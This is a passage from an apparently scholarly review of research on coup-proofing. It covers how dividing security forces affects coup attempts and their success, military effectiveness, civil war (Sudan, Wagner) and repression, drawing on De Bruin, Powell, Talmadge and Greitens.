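Their argument relies partly on polarization, which is greatest when two equal sides face each other. Saudi Arabia in 1998, with nine army brigades and eight in the National Guard, had an effective number of 2.0, very close to their turning point. A country with many small forces may be worse off because no single force can stop a coup without help, the problem Tyson and Smith describe. But a curve with a turning point can fit data that a straight line doesn't, even if the turn is an accident, so this result needs support from other periods and measures.

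De Bruin also finds no sign that counterbalancing deters coup attempts, and her data are better suited to the question. Counterbalancing may still deter particular plots, but a large, general effect would probably have appeared in at least one of Powell's three measures or in hers.

Researchers can also make a result appear or disappear by choosing which other factors to include. To find out how much this matters, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 factors that earlier studies had linked to coups. They ran more than three million regressions on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Each regression included the tested factor, seven common factors such as income and time since the last coup, and up to three others. A factor counted as robust if nearly all its estimates pointed in the same direction.

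The effective number of forces was statistically significant in only 1.1 percent of about 32,600 regressions, and the estimates were split almost evenly between more coups and fewer. When Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself in other years, the share of significant results rose to 26 percent, still far from robust. Slow economic growth, government crises and purges were among the factors that were robust.

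Four earlier studies on the list used the same measure. Bell and Sudduth found fewer coup attempts where forces were more divided, Böhmelt and Pilster found a curved relationship between division and attempts, and the other two found no clear relationship.

In a short review of De Bruin's book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, Gutmann, one of the three authors, wrote that this work had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He noted that this was consistent with De Bruin's findings, which is true for coup attempts. But the three million regressions did not test whether attempts succeeded, so they don't count against her claim that counterbalancing makes coups fail. They also tested only for linear relationships, so they would probably have missed the curved one that Böhmelt and Pilster found.

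The results are also less precise than the number of regressions suggests, because all three million use the same set of coups. The average estimate for one extra effective force was close to zero, but the average margin of error was about 0.14 percentage points a month either way, or roughly 1.6 points a year. Powell puts the yearly risk for a civilian government at 2.7 percent. A typical regression in this study is therefore compatible with an extra force either cutting or increasing that risk by more than half. Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing such a strict test doesn't show that a factor is irrelevant.

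### Whether attempts succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper that uses an updated version of Powell and Thyne's list, counts 245 successes in 491 attempts. The success rate varies widely by country, from 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti to none of 13 in Venezuela.

Estimating what affects a coup's success is hard because plotters choose when to act. If a divided army deters all but the best-prepared plotters, the few coups that still happen might succeed fairly often, and a simple comparison would make the division look useless. Powell therefore used a two-stage model, which first estimates the chance of a coup in a given country and year, then uses that estimate to adjust the chance of success.

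This table gives his results for a ruler who moves from a low level of division (the 20th percentile) to a high one (the 80th).

| Measure of division | Country-years with a coup in the test | Coup attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramilitaries' share of all troops | 231 | No clear change | Falls by 31 percent |
| Belkin and Schofer's measure | 83 | No clear change | Falls from 69 percent to 36 |
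| Effective number of forces | 141 | No clear change | Falls from 77 percent to 22 |

These effects are large, but the evidence for them is weak. All three estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional threshold, at which one in ten tests would find an effect where none exists. For the effective number, plausible values range from no effect to about twice the estimate. The results of the two-stage adjustment also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The adjustment works best when some factor is known to affect whether plotters act but not whether they win, and Powell put nearly the same factors into both stages.

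Powell's article from the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers a shorter period, 1961 to 2000, and calls coup-proofing an effective deterrent. According to Jin, the published results show no significant link between the effective number and either coup attempts or their success, but they show that paramilitary forces reduce both. The dissertation differed on two of these points, finding that paramilitaries had no clear effect on attempts and that the effective number did affect success. Because the same researcher got different results from closely related data, there is reason not to put much weight on any single coefficient.

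Powell's example is Zaire, whose forces were less divided than average before 1975 but among the most divided tenth in the world by 1980. Mobutu had a presidential division, a civil guard, a gendarmerie and several other forces. Steven Metz, an American analyst, wrote in 1996 that this structure had not prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. Powell adds that Metz was counting plots that nobody had put into action. Mobutu had also more than doubled spending per soldier between 1966 and 1975, so one can't tell from this case whether rival forces or money kept him in power.

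De Bruin's work is the best evidence that counterbalancing makes coups fail. Hamilton College, where she teaches, summarizes her 2018 article as finding that counterbalancing lowers the success rate of coup attempts but doesn't reduce their number. She reaches the same conclusion in her book. Military strength probably doesn't explain the result, since The Strategy Bridge reports that she found it only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success.

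Böhmelt and Pilster disagree, since they found no reliable effect on coup outcomes. But their measure leaves out command and location, which should matter most once troops are moving through the capital. Gutmann suggests checking how the results for coup success change with different measures of counterbalancing. This would be useful because if her result appears only with her measure, either that measure is better or the finding is fragile.

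Some reviews do not clearly distinguish coup attempts from successful coups. Powell (2017) writes that coup-proofing efforts can "effectively reduce the likelihood of coups" and cites De Bruin among others, but De Bruin's results support this only if "coups" means successful ones.

A ruler's chance of losing power in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If the chance of an attempt is 3 percent a year, the fall in the success rate that Powell reports, from 69 percent to 36, would cut the yearly risk of being overthrown from about 2.1 percent to 1.1. Over twenty years, the risk would drop from about 34 percent to 20. If the new force also angered the army and provoked more attempts, the number of attempts would have to almost double to cancel this benefit.

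A ruler may still dislike this trade-off, because failed coups can kill people and plotters need to succeed only once. Counterweights also make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. Failed coups can harm everyone else too, because rulers often use them to justify repression, as De Bruin points out. After the failed 2016 coup, Erdoğan purged the military and the civil service, arrested opponents and closed news organizations.

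These results fit poorly with Capozza's theory, which implies that good defences make coup attempts rarer but no less likely to succeed. De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed but no rarer. One explanation is that plotters often misjudge whether the guard will fight, so they attempt coups they would have dropped if they had known. Another is that officers who resent the guard accept a lower chance of success. A third is that guards do deter coups, but the statistics don't show it because the rulers most likely to face a coup are also the ones who build guards.

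### Who fights, and Niger's presidential guard

De Bruin closely studied 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, to find out why counterbalancing makes coups fail. If the main cause was difficulty coordinating, plotters should mostly have struggled to win over people in other forces. If it was resistance, they should have mobilized their troops and then met a counterweight that fought them or seemed about to. The Strategy Bridge reports that resistance was much more prominent in these cases.

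All 16 plots in this sample became coup attempts. If rival forces make plotting so difficult that some officers give up, the sample omits those plots and makes coordination barriers seem less important than they are. The cases are therefore good evidence about why coups fail once they have started, but they can't show how many plots were abandoned before that. The cross-national data suggest that not many were, since counterbalanced rulers don't seem to face fewer attempts. But this assumes that those rulers would otherwise have faced about as many attempts as other rulers.

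Whether a guard resists a coup also depends on whether it has more to lose if the ruler falls than if he stays. In March 2021, Niger's presidential guard drove off soldiers who attacked the presidential palace days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration. On 26 July 2023, the same guard detained Bazoum. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the guard both times, and by the time of the 2023 coup Bazoum had decided to dismiss him.

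In 2023 the other forces had to decide whether to rescue President Bazoum. His office announced that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack Tchiani's men if they did not back down. The next day the army command endorsed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. This is close to what Singh would predict. The presidential guard was also holding Bazoum, so an attack might have killed him.

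A dataset might list the same number of counterweights for Niger in 2021, when a coup failed, and in 2023, when one succeeded. The difference was the relationship between one general and one president, which a count of forces doesn't measure. Niger is consistent with De Bruin's finding, because a guard can make coups less likely to succeed on average and still carry one out. The case also shows a weakness in using the same unit as both the ruler's last defence and closest escort. If that unit changes sides, it already has the ruler in its custody, and the loyal forces have very little time to coordinate.

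### New forces and Ghana's 1966 coup

De Bruin finds that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. She argues that soldiers resent a rival that takes money, equipment and status from them. They may also want to act before the new force is ready to fight, though resentment alone would be enough to explain the result.

Her main example of provocation is Ghana. Its first president, Kwame Nkrumah, survived assassination attempts in 1962 and 1964. He built up the President's Own Guard Regiment with Soviet help, and by 1965 it answered to him rather than to the army's commanders. Army officers saw new equipment going to the regiment while their own men were short of uniforms and boots. On 24 February 1966, while Nkrumah was on his way to Hanoi, army and police officers seized the capital. Guardsmen at his official residence fought for several hours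 before surrendering.

The guard therefore resisted the coup, as De Bruin's theory predicts, but it was too weak to win. Some of the officers behind the coup wrote in their memoirs that they had resented the guard, which is fairly direct evidence of a motive. But having overthrown a government, they had reason to present themselves as defenders of a mistreated army. They had other grievances too. The economy was in trouble, and in 1965 Nkrumah had forced out the army's two most senior generals. Ghana shows how a new guard can add to the reasons for a coup, but we can't conclude from this case that the officers would have stayed loyal without one.

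De Bruin compares Ghana with three other governments that created counterweights in the same period. In Mali, President Modibo Keïta relied on a popular militia and fell to a coup in 1968. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba used militarized police and stayed in power. Army officers may resent a police force less because they don't see policing as their job. But Castro had also replaced the old army with his own revolutionary forces, so his officers had unusually little reason to want to overthrow him.

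The type of force also seems to matter in De Bruin's wider data. New militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police show no significant effect. Ghana is thus an odd example, because presidential guards don't usually seem to provoke coups. Ghana may differ because Nkrumah favoured his guard unusually openly. But splitting the data by type also leaves fewer cases of each, so the effect of guards could be as large as that of militias and still not be statistically significant.

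### Frightened rulers and failed coups

The same pattern could appear even if new forces did not provoke coups. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may rush to create a guard. If the plotters strike a few months later, the records will show a new force followed by a coup attempt, although the threat came first. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin acknowledges this problem and can't show from her data that her explanation is right.

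A hypothetical example shows how misleading the pattern could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 country-years follow a failed coup. The chance of a coup attempt is 30 percent in those years and 3 percent in the other 900, whether or not the ruler creates a new force. Rulers create one in half of the years after failed coups but in only 5 percent of the others. A coup attempt then follows in about 17 percent of the 95 country-years with a new force and in 4.5 percent of the rest, so attempts are almost four times as likely after a new force is created, even though creating one has no effect.

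The gap between 30 percent and 3 is plausible. Powell estimates that a country has a 38 percent chance of another coup attempt in the year after a coup, whether or not the first one succeeded. The figure falls to 17 percent after five years without a coup and to about 5 percent after ten. Statisticians can adjust for past coups because these are on record, but they can't easily adjust for a warning that a president received from his intelligence chief.

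It's unclear whether fear of a coup usually drives rulers to divide their forces. According to Jin, several writers, including Quinlivan, think rulers coup-proof when a coup becomes more likely, while Sudduth and others think they do so when it becomes less likely. Sudduth's argument about purges also applies to creating a new guard, because the army can still crush the guard during the months it takes to recruit and train it.

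In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) asks how dictators manage to add rival forces without provoking the army, and argues that they are more likely to do so after a failed coup. He tests this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counterbalancing after failed coups with the change over the same period in autocracies that had none. For example, if the average number of rival forces rose from 2 to 2.6 in the first group and from 2 to 2.2 in the second, the estimated effect of a failed coup would be 0.4. Kyzym finds a statistically significant effect but calls it moderate.

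The comparison removes fixed differences between countries, such as a long history of rivalry between army and police. But it is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without a failed coup. A ruler already quarrelling with the army might have created a new force anyway, and the same quarrel could have caused the coup.

Kyzym illustrates his argument with Sierra Leone and Turkey. In Sierra Leone, Stevens survived a coup attempt in 1971 and then built up a militarized police force. In Turkey, within two weeks of the failed coup of July 2016, the government had put the gendarmerie fully under the interior ministry, which gave Erdoğan a counterweight without recruiting anyone. It also disbanded the presidential guard regiment, which he could not trust because some of its members had joined the coup. A measure based only on the size of each force could miss the gendarmerie's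 transfer, but De Bruin's records of who supervises each force are designed to catch such changes.

After a failed coup, a ruler can more easily make changes that officers would normally resist, because the plotters are in prison, their friends are afraid of being linked to them, and the government has an excuse. He also has more reason to fear the army, having just learned that part of it wants him gone. Kyzym's result fits both explanations, which have different implications for the rest of the evidence.

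Counterbalancing could still deter or provoke coup attempts, even though the absence of an effect on attempts looks like the firmest result in this research. If rulers mostly divide their forces out of fear, countries with many counterweights were already in more danger, so the fact that they had no more attempts than other countries could mean that counterbalancing deters plotters. If rulers mostly wait until they are safe, those countries should have had fewer attempts anyway, so the fact that they had just as many could mean that counterbalancing provokes plotters.

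*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa, uses data on coups from 1950 to 2013 to argue that coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and keeps rulers in office longer, but doesn't make officers generally less inclined to attempt coups. This agrees with De Bruin's finding that dividing the security forces does more to defeat coups than to deter them. A ruler who survives for thirty years may therefore face a serious threat throughout.

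Researchers would learn more if some rulers divided their forces for reasons unrelated to their own danger. Imitation could produce such cases, but a ruler who copies other countries may be responding to a danger they share. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster argue in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that rulers consider how far similar countries have divided their forces, and those similar countries are ones with comparable institutions or histories of coups.

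## Studies of battlefield performance and civil war

A ruler who divides the security forces to survive a coup may later need them to fight a war. Scholars have long suspected that coup-proofed armies fight badly. More recently, they have studied whether coup-proofing also makes civil war more likely.

### How coup-proofing weakens an army

The most detailed battlefield evidence comes from political scientist Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which examines how armies promote officers, train, organize command and share information. In all four areas, a ruler who fears a coup has reason to do the opposite of what a war requires.

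An officer who wins battles earns the trust of his troops and of other commanders, which he would also need to stage a coup. Many rulers therefore trade competence for loyalty, promoting relatives and party members over better soldiers. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) argues that some go further and remove officers because they are good. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission in South Vietnam complained that efficient officers kept losing their posts.

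A ruler who fears a coup has reason to restrict training, because it teaches units to move quickly and together and gives them an excuse to be on the road with live ammunition. In the first half of 1969, two-thirds of South Vietnam's combat battalions did no training, and only 4 percent did a month or more. Talmadge uses such evidence against Quinlivan's claim that coup-proofing rulers encourage skill in the regular army. Her evidence is stronger than his, especially because Iraq, one of his three cases, also restricted training.

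Rulers also keep decisions at the top. Suppose a battalion sees the enemy crossing a river and needs permission from the capital to respond. If the request passes through brigade, division and corps, and each step takes an hour in each direction, the answer arrives eight hours later. Saddam Hussein's orders specified even the size of individual trenches, according to Bharadvaj and Woods (2022) in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*.

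Finally, officers become afraid to share information. A commander who talks to the commanders of neighbouring units may look like a plotter, and one who reports a defeat may be shot for it. Senior Iraqi officers later said they had often learned more from the news media than from their commanders at the front.

These weaknesses compound one another. In a modern attack, the artillery has to stop firing just before the infantry arrives, and somebody has to change the timing if the infantry is late. That takes a capable officer, practice, authority and units that share information. If each is present four times in five, independently of the others, all four are present only about two times in five.

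### Two Vietnams, and Iraq against Iran

Talmadge compares countries that shared many of the traits usually used to explain military strength. North and South Vietnam had similar populations, incomes and colonial histories, and politicians in both interfered heavily with the army. The North's ruling party had little fear of a coup and interfered to make its army fight better. The South's leaders had good reason to fear one, and most of their army fought badly despite enormous American aid.

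The South's 1st Division was an exception. It served near the northern border, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and the government let it adopt practices much closer to the North's. At Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the North's offensive of 1972, it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. Since the division drew on much the same people and equipment as the rest of the army, southern culture can't explain why other units did so much worse. But some of its skill may have come from regularly fighting a capable enemy rather than from government policy, and it did not stand out when South Vietnam collapsed in 1975.

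Iraq offers a comparison over time. It invaded Iran in 1980, lost most of its gains by mid-1982 and then fought on its own soil for years. *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge's 2011 thesis on the same wars, uses captured recordings of Saddam's meetings to trace what he changed. In 1984 he wondered aloud whether to bring generals out of retirement to lead companies, because his junior officers were so poor. The main reforms came in 1986 and 1987, mainly in the Republican Guard.

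| | Iraqi army early in the war | Republican Guard after the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Party loyalty and ties to Saddam's home region counted most | Performance in battle counted more, and the best officers from other units joined the Guard |
| Training | Little, and rarely realistic | Day and night, including attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
| Command | Baghdad made most decisions and rotated officers often | Field commanders ran battles, and rotation stopped |
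| Information | Officers feared talking to one another or reporting losses | The services could plan together and share reports |

When Iran attacked the Faw peninsula, in Iraq's far south, in 1986, Iraqi commanders did not report how serious the assault was, and their counterattacks failed. Early in 1987, near Basra, Republican Guard units held firm after some regular units had broken. But when the Iraqis counterattacked there, the infantry went south-west, the tanks went south-east, and the artillery supported neither.

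In April 1988 Iraq attacked Faw with about 100,000 men. Guard units landed on the coast and pushed north while a regular army corps drove south to meet them, with artillery and aircraft supporting both. The two forces retook the peninsula within 35 hours. Four more successful offensives followed, and the war was over by the end of August.

The victory is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Talmadge's figures for the Iranian garrison range from 5,000 to 15,000, so the Iraqis outnumbered it by at least six to one. They also used nerve gas and attacked on the first day of Ramadan, and Iran was running short of volunteers. Bharadvaj and Woods think foreign support did more than better soldiering to save Iraq. Iraq's coordination is stronger evidence, because in earlier battles Iraq had better weapons and sometimes greater numbers but did not coordinate its forces nearly as well. Two regular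 divisions that had received extra training also did well at Faw. But the Guard improved partly by taking other units' best officers, so its record overstates the benefit to the army as a whole.

Iran fits Talmadge's theory less well. Its rulers kept the Revolutionary Guards apart from the regular army, and the two rarely managed to combine infantry, tanks and artillery. But the theory also predicts that such an army will fall apart, and Iranian volunteers kept attacking together for years despite terrible losses. Religious and revolutionary conviction may have held them together, though it did not improve their ability to coordinate an attack.

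### Casualty statistics

*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) provides a wider test. It compares pairs of attackers and defenders by how many soldiers the attacker lost for each defender it killed. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the higher this ratio was. Sudduth treats this as evidence about counterbalancing in particular, which makes it more relevant to divided forces than Talmadge's broader set of practices.

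The result covers many more armies than Talmadge could study closely, but casualty ratios are a crude measure of skill. An army that surrenders at once may lose few men, and one with better aircraft may kill many without fighting well. There were also only about two dozen interstate wars in those years, and several involved Israel or Iraq, so a few countries can strongly affect the result.

Rulers also choose whether to fight. Powell's dissertation finds that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting disputes with other states. If coup-proofed rulers attack only when they expect an easy win, statistics on battlefield performance will understate how much coup-proofing weakens their armies.

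### Whether rulers can relax in wartime

Iraq's reforms suggest that coup-proofing need not ruin an army, because a ruler can stop when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger. Stalin also loosened his control over the Red Army as the war with Germany went on. On this view, a sensible ruler can fix a weak peacetime army when necessary.

Rulers are often late to fix the damage that coup-proofing does to their armies. Saddam made small changes in 1982, when Iranian forces drove his army out of Iran, but did not make large ones until 1986. Iran's leaders never made large changes. South Vietnam's leaders had less reason to, since American troops came to the rescue when their army did badly.

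Talmadge explains that a coup can remove a ruler in hours, while a war usually leaves time to adapt. For example, if relaxing controls would raise a ruler's yearly risk of falling to a coup from 2 percent to 6 but cut his risk of a fatal defeat from 3 percent to 1, he is safer keeping them. Relaxing them makes him safer only when the war is going much worse, such as when it would cut the risk of defeat from 12 percent to 4. Many soldiers may die before the war reaches that point, but he weighs only the risks to himself.

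Rulers may also overestimate the danger of loosening control over their armies. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup falls during long interstate wars, and they think this is because such wars block many of the ways officers plot. But rulers decide how tightly to control their armies during those wars, so a particular ruler can't infer from the average risk what would happen if he loosened control.

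While Saddam relaxed his coup-proofing during the Iran-Iraq War, he also built the Special Republican Guard to protect himself in Baghdad. After the war, he removed much of the leadership that had made the Republican Guard effective. This seems to conflict with McMahon and Slantchev's finding that he kept most of his wartime high command, though they traced a different group of officers. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) links the return of coup-proofing to Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003.

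*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders whose armies are weakened by coup-proofing make up for it with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraq's use of gas fits this argument. If the pattern is general, coup-proofing also harms neighbouring countries.

### Excluding rivals and risking rebellion

Allies and poison gas help less against rebels at home, who may live among the ruler's own people. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell (2014) argues that African leaders have built up the forces that stop coups while neglecting the regular armies that have to fight insurgents. This would help explain why rebellions such as the M23 movement's in eastern Congo continued as coups became rarer.

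A coup-proofed state may still have excellent troops in its palace guard who could fight rebels. Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, argues that a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to let them leave the capital. In authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavy coup-proofing went with a considerably higher chance of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference when it was low. This pattern fits Powell's explanation, though a country where officers are plotting may also have other troubles that encourage rebels.

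Elected governments have also left themselves without troops. Powell recounts that within six months of the end of the War of Independence, the United States cut its army to 700 men, and soon after to about 80, partly because many politicians thought a standing army dangerous to liberty. When farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, the state put down the rebellion with a militia paid for largely by Boston merchants.

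Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, examines who holds power as well as how the army is organized. He asks why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa shut other ethnic groups out of government when this may start a civil war. He attributes the exclusion to a commitment problem among allies who share power under a personal ruler. Each could use his position to seize the state, and none can convince the others that he won't. The ruler therefore expels an ally and that ally's supporters. An ally with a ministry and friends in the garrison might seize power overnight, but once expelled he has to raise an army in the provinces, which can take years.

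A ruler who excludes a rival ethnic group trades the sudden danger of a coup for the slower danger of rebellion. According to Sudduth, Roessler's data show that purging rivals together with their ethnic groups makes coup attempts less likely. Baturo and Olar found that dismissals make them more likely, but they counted individual ministers, whose friends may keep their posts and troops. It is harder to show that exclusion causes the rebellions that follow, because rulers are most likely to exclude groups they already expect to rebel.

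### When a coup becomes a war

Counterweights can cause civil war more directly. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when the ruler has an armed counterweight. If a counterweight resists a coup but can't defeat it quickly, the fighting has time to spread.

De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. In 1963 officers removed the elected president, Juan Bosch, without bloodshed. In April 1965 other officers overthrew the government that had followed, hoping to restore Bosch. General Elías Wessin y Wessin, who commanded a separate force with its own tanks outside the capital, fought them. The rebels handed out weapons to civilians, and within days the United States had landed troops. Wessin's force had also existed in 1963, when he helped to overthrow Bosch. The force made a war possible, but whether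 one broke out depended on which side he took.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Exclusion and counterbalancing have both contributed to civil war in Sudan. Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, seized power in 1989 with the help of Hassan al-Turabi's Islamist movement. They fell out ten years later, and Bashir drove Turabi from power. Some of Turabi's followers from Darfur, in the west, then helped to found one of the two main rebel groups that went to war there in 2003. They had lost the government posts that might have helped them stage a coup, and had gone home to raise an army. This fits the trade-off Roessler describes, in which excluding rivals lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. However, people in Darfur also had long-standing grievances over land and neglect, and the other rebel group did not come from Turabi's movement.

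Many of the Sudanese army's soldiers were Darfuris whom the government did not trust to fight in Darfur, so it armed Arab militias known as the Janjaweed. In 2013 it formed some of them into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (Hemedti). A 2017 law made the RSF part of the armed forces on paper but had it answer to the president, Omar al-Bashir. By then Bashir also valued it as protection against his own army. Hemedti did not depend on Bashir for money, because he had income from gold and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates paid for his fighters in Yemen.

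In April 2019, after months of protests, the RSF joined the army in removing Bashir. De Bruin expects a guard to resist a coup because it fears being disbanded, but this fear was weaker for the RSF, which was too large and rich to disband easily. Hemedti became deputy head of the new ruling council. A counterweight may therefore become less reliable as it grows stronger, because it no longer needs the ruler who created it.

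In October 2021 the army and the RSF together overthrew the civilians they had been sharing power with. A plan to restore civilian government then required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. On 15 April 2023 the two forces began fighting in Khartoum, and each accused the other of starting it.

Neither the army nor the RSF could win quickly. The RSF had tens of thousands of fighters in and around the capital. The army had aircraft, tanks and artillery, but for years had relied on militias for much of its infantry. It lost most of Khartoum and recovered the city only in March 2025, by which time it depended on several other parallel forces, including Islamist brigades, former Darfur rebels and the fighters of an RSF commander who had changed sides.

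In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, after a siege of about eighteen months, and killed large numbers of civilians. By the end of the year the RSF had a rival government in Darfur, and the army held the capital, the north and the east. The two were fighting over the Kordofan region in between. The war had driven some 12 million people from their homes.

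Foreign weapons and money have kept the war going, so the division of the security forces alone can't explain its length. UN experts have said reports that the Emirates armed the RSF are credible, but the Emirates deny arming it. Still, a coup inside a single army would hardly have begun with two forces this large, each with its own commander and income, facing each other in the capital.

### Wagner's mutiny

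Russia came close to similar trouble in June 2023. Wagner was a private military company that fought for the Russian state in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. The defence ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 24 June his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. He ordered the column back that evening, after President Lukashenko of Belarus brokered a deal.

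Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, not President Putin. If that was true, his revolt was a mutiny, not a coup, by Powell and Thyne's definition. Hardly any ground troops tried to stop the column or joined it, much as Singh would expect of officers waiting to see who would win. Wagner was less able than the RSF to fight a long war because it relied on the Russian state for most of its money and ammunition. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the revolt, and the government broke up or absorbed most of his force.

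### The price of division

Both crises followed an attempt to put a separate force under the regular military. A force that gives up its own command can no longer defend itself if the government breaks its promises, so it has reason to fight while it still can. This makes a strong counterweight dangerous to remove, even for a later government that did not create it.

On the battlefield, having separate forces seems to do less harm than keeping them from working together. Saddam never merged the Republican Guard with the regular army, yet they fought well together at Faw once they could train and plan properly. A ruler might therefore keep a separate guard with its own reasons to resist a coup, but remove the barriers to coordination and let the army become as good as it can. De Bruin finds that those barriers are a less important safeguard than the guard's reasons to resist. Talmadge doubts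 that many rulers who fear a coup would take the risk, because even a good guard can't be sure of beating a capable army.

The added risk of civil war may look small to the ruler. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 3 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and that a counterweight raises the chance of an attempt becoming a civil war from 2 percent to 8 percent. The yearly risk of such a war would then rise from 6 to 24 in 10,000. In the earlier example based on Powell's estimates, dividing the security forces cut the ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown by one percentage point, or 100 in 10,000. Many rulers would accept that trade-off, but most of the harm from a war like Sudan's falls on people who had no say in the decision.

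## Evidence on whether divided forces obey orders to repress

Dividing the security forces can also harm civilians without a war, if it gives the ruler a force willing to arrest, torture or shoot them. In the earlier five-unit example, independence made it easier to find a unit that would fire on protesters, but each unit's willingness to obey was fixed. Research on dictatorships suggests that dividing the forces can also make the forces themselves more violent.

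### Rival agencies and violence against civilians

*Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (Greitens, 2013) compares Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea under anti-communist dictators. Greitens argues that a ruler who mainly fears a coup wants fragmented, exclusive security agencies, which compete with one another and recruit from a narrow group, while a ruler who mainly fears the public wants a single coordinated system with informers throughout society. She calls this choice the coercive dilemma in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), the book that grew out of this research.

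Fragmented and exclusive agencies tend to gather poor intelligence. They keep information from rival agencies and spend time watching them. Their agents may not speak the local language or know anyone who would tell them about a planned protest. Agents who don't know who is organizing against the ruler arrest and torture many people who aren't. They also have more reason to be violent, because each agency wants to impress the ruler with the number of enemies it catches, and agents feel less restraint towards people outside their own group.

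Taiwan's Nationalist government had agencies of this kind when it took over the island from Japan in 1945. It replaced many Taiwanese police officers with mainlanders and brought its feuding intelligence services with it. In February 1947 the seizure of a street seller's cigarettes set off an uprising, and the crackdown killed an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people. Greitens reports that some commanders tried to use more force than rival units. One colonel recalled that his soldiers shot people who did not understand their questions and kept walking.

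By 1950 Chiang Kai-shek had lost the mainland to the communists, and Greitens argues that he feared the population more than rival generals. He and his son put the intelligence agencies under one coordinating bureau, recruited more Taiwanese and built a huge network of informers. Greitens writes that citizens under such a system give up their privacy but less often lose their lives. The government admitted to 23,000 political arrests in the first eight months of 1950, while the police reported only 1,345 arrests in the first ten months of 1964. Martial law lasted until 1987, but three-quarters of the documented political cases had occurred by 1960.

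Violence might have fallen anyway, since the government had already killed or jailed many of its opponents and frightened the rest. Greitens answers that the government did not return to its earlier violence when protests grew in the 1970s and 1980s. The government had also changed how it rewarded arrests. Under rules from 1950, informers received 30 percent of a convicted spy's confiscated property and those who built the case could share another 35 percent, so agents invented spies. Later, all the property went to the treasury, which paid smaller rewards. A ruler could make that change without merging any agencies, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall in violence the change explains.

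Ferdinand Marcos split internal security in the Philippines among four commanders after he declared martial law in 1972. Each commander had his own agents and interrogation rooms. After an early wave of mass arrests, arrests fell but killings rose. An association of former prisoners estimated that his forces tortured 35,000 people.

One former prisoner told Greitens that a constabulary unit had tortured him for a night while asking questions meant for members of a different communist party. Military intelligence had reported the split between the two parties in 1967, but the interrogators did not know about it. Agents also had good reason to take prisoners, since the officer whose unit caught one communist leader received a promotion and 180,000 pesos. Another prisoner was treated better after an interrogator recognized him as the nephew of his former commanding officer, which fits Greitens's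 argument that social ties restrain violence.

South Korea is harder to interpret. Prosecutors indicted about 500 people a year for political offences under Park Chung-hee. Under Chun Doo-hwan they indicted about 100 a year until 1985 and 250 a year after that. Both men kept people from the Cholla region out of the top security posts. Park's forces used violence against 37 percent of protests there, but Chun's did so against only 4 percent. Greitens thinks the rate fell because Chun staffed the riot police with conscripts from all over the country.

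But this measure counts a beating and a massacre each as one violent response. In May 1980, while Chun was consolidating power, paratroopers and other soldiers killed well over a hundred people in Kwangju, Cholla's main city. The indictment figures also leave out a reported 39,000 people his government held in a re-education camp. Chun may have needed less violence in Cholla later because people there remembered the killings of 1980.

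Critics have also questioned how Greitens classifies the agencies. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, a set of reviews of her book by Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019), Joseph Wright points out that she treats Park's merger of the military's counter-intelligence units as evidence of fragmentation, while Luttwak cites it as ending competition between them. Greitens's dissertation describes Park's early security apparatus as unitary, while her book lists his apparatus as fragmented. If South Korea under Park can fit either category, it is weak evidence for the theory.

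Her staffing figures also need caution. The book lists one member of the security forces for every 132 people in Taiwan and one for every 1,120 in the Philippines. According to the dissertation, the Taiwanese figure compares one agency's informers with the adult population, while the Philippine figure compares police with the whole population. The contrast between the two countries is still the best evidence for her theory, because violence fell in Taiwan as the security agencies came together and rose in the Philippines as they competed.

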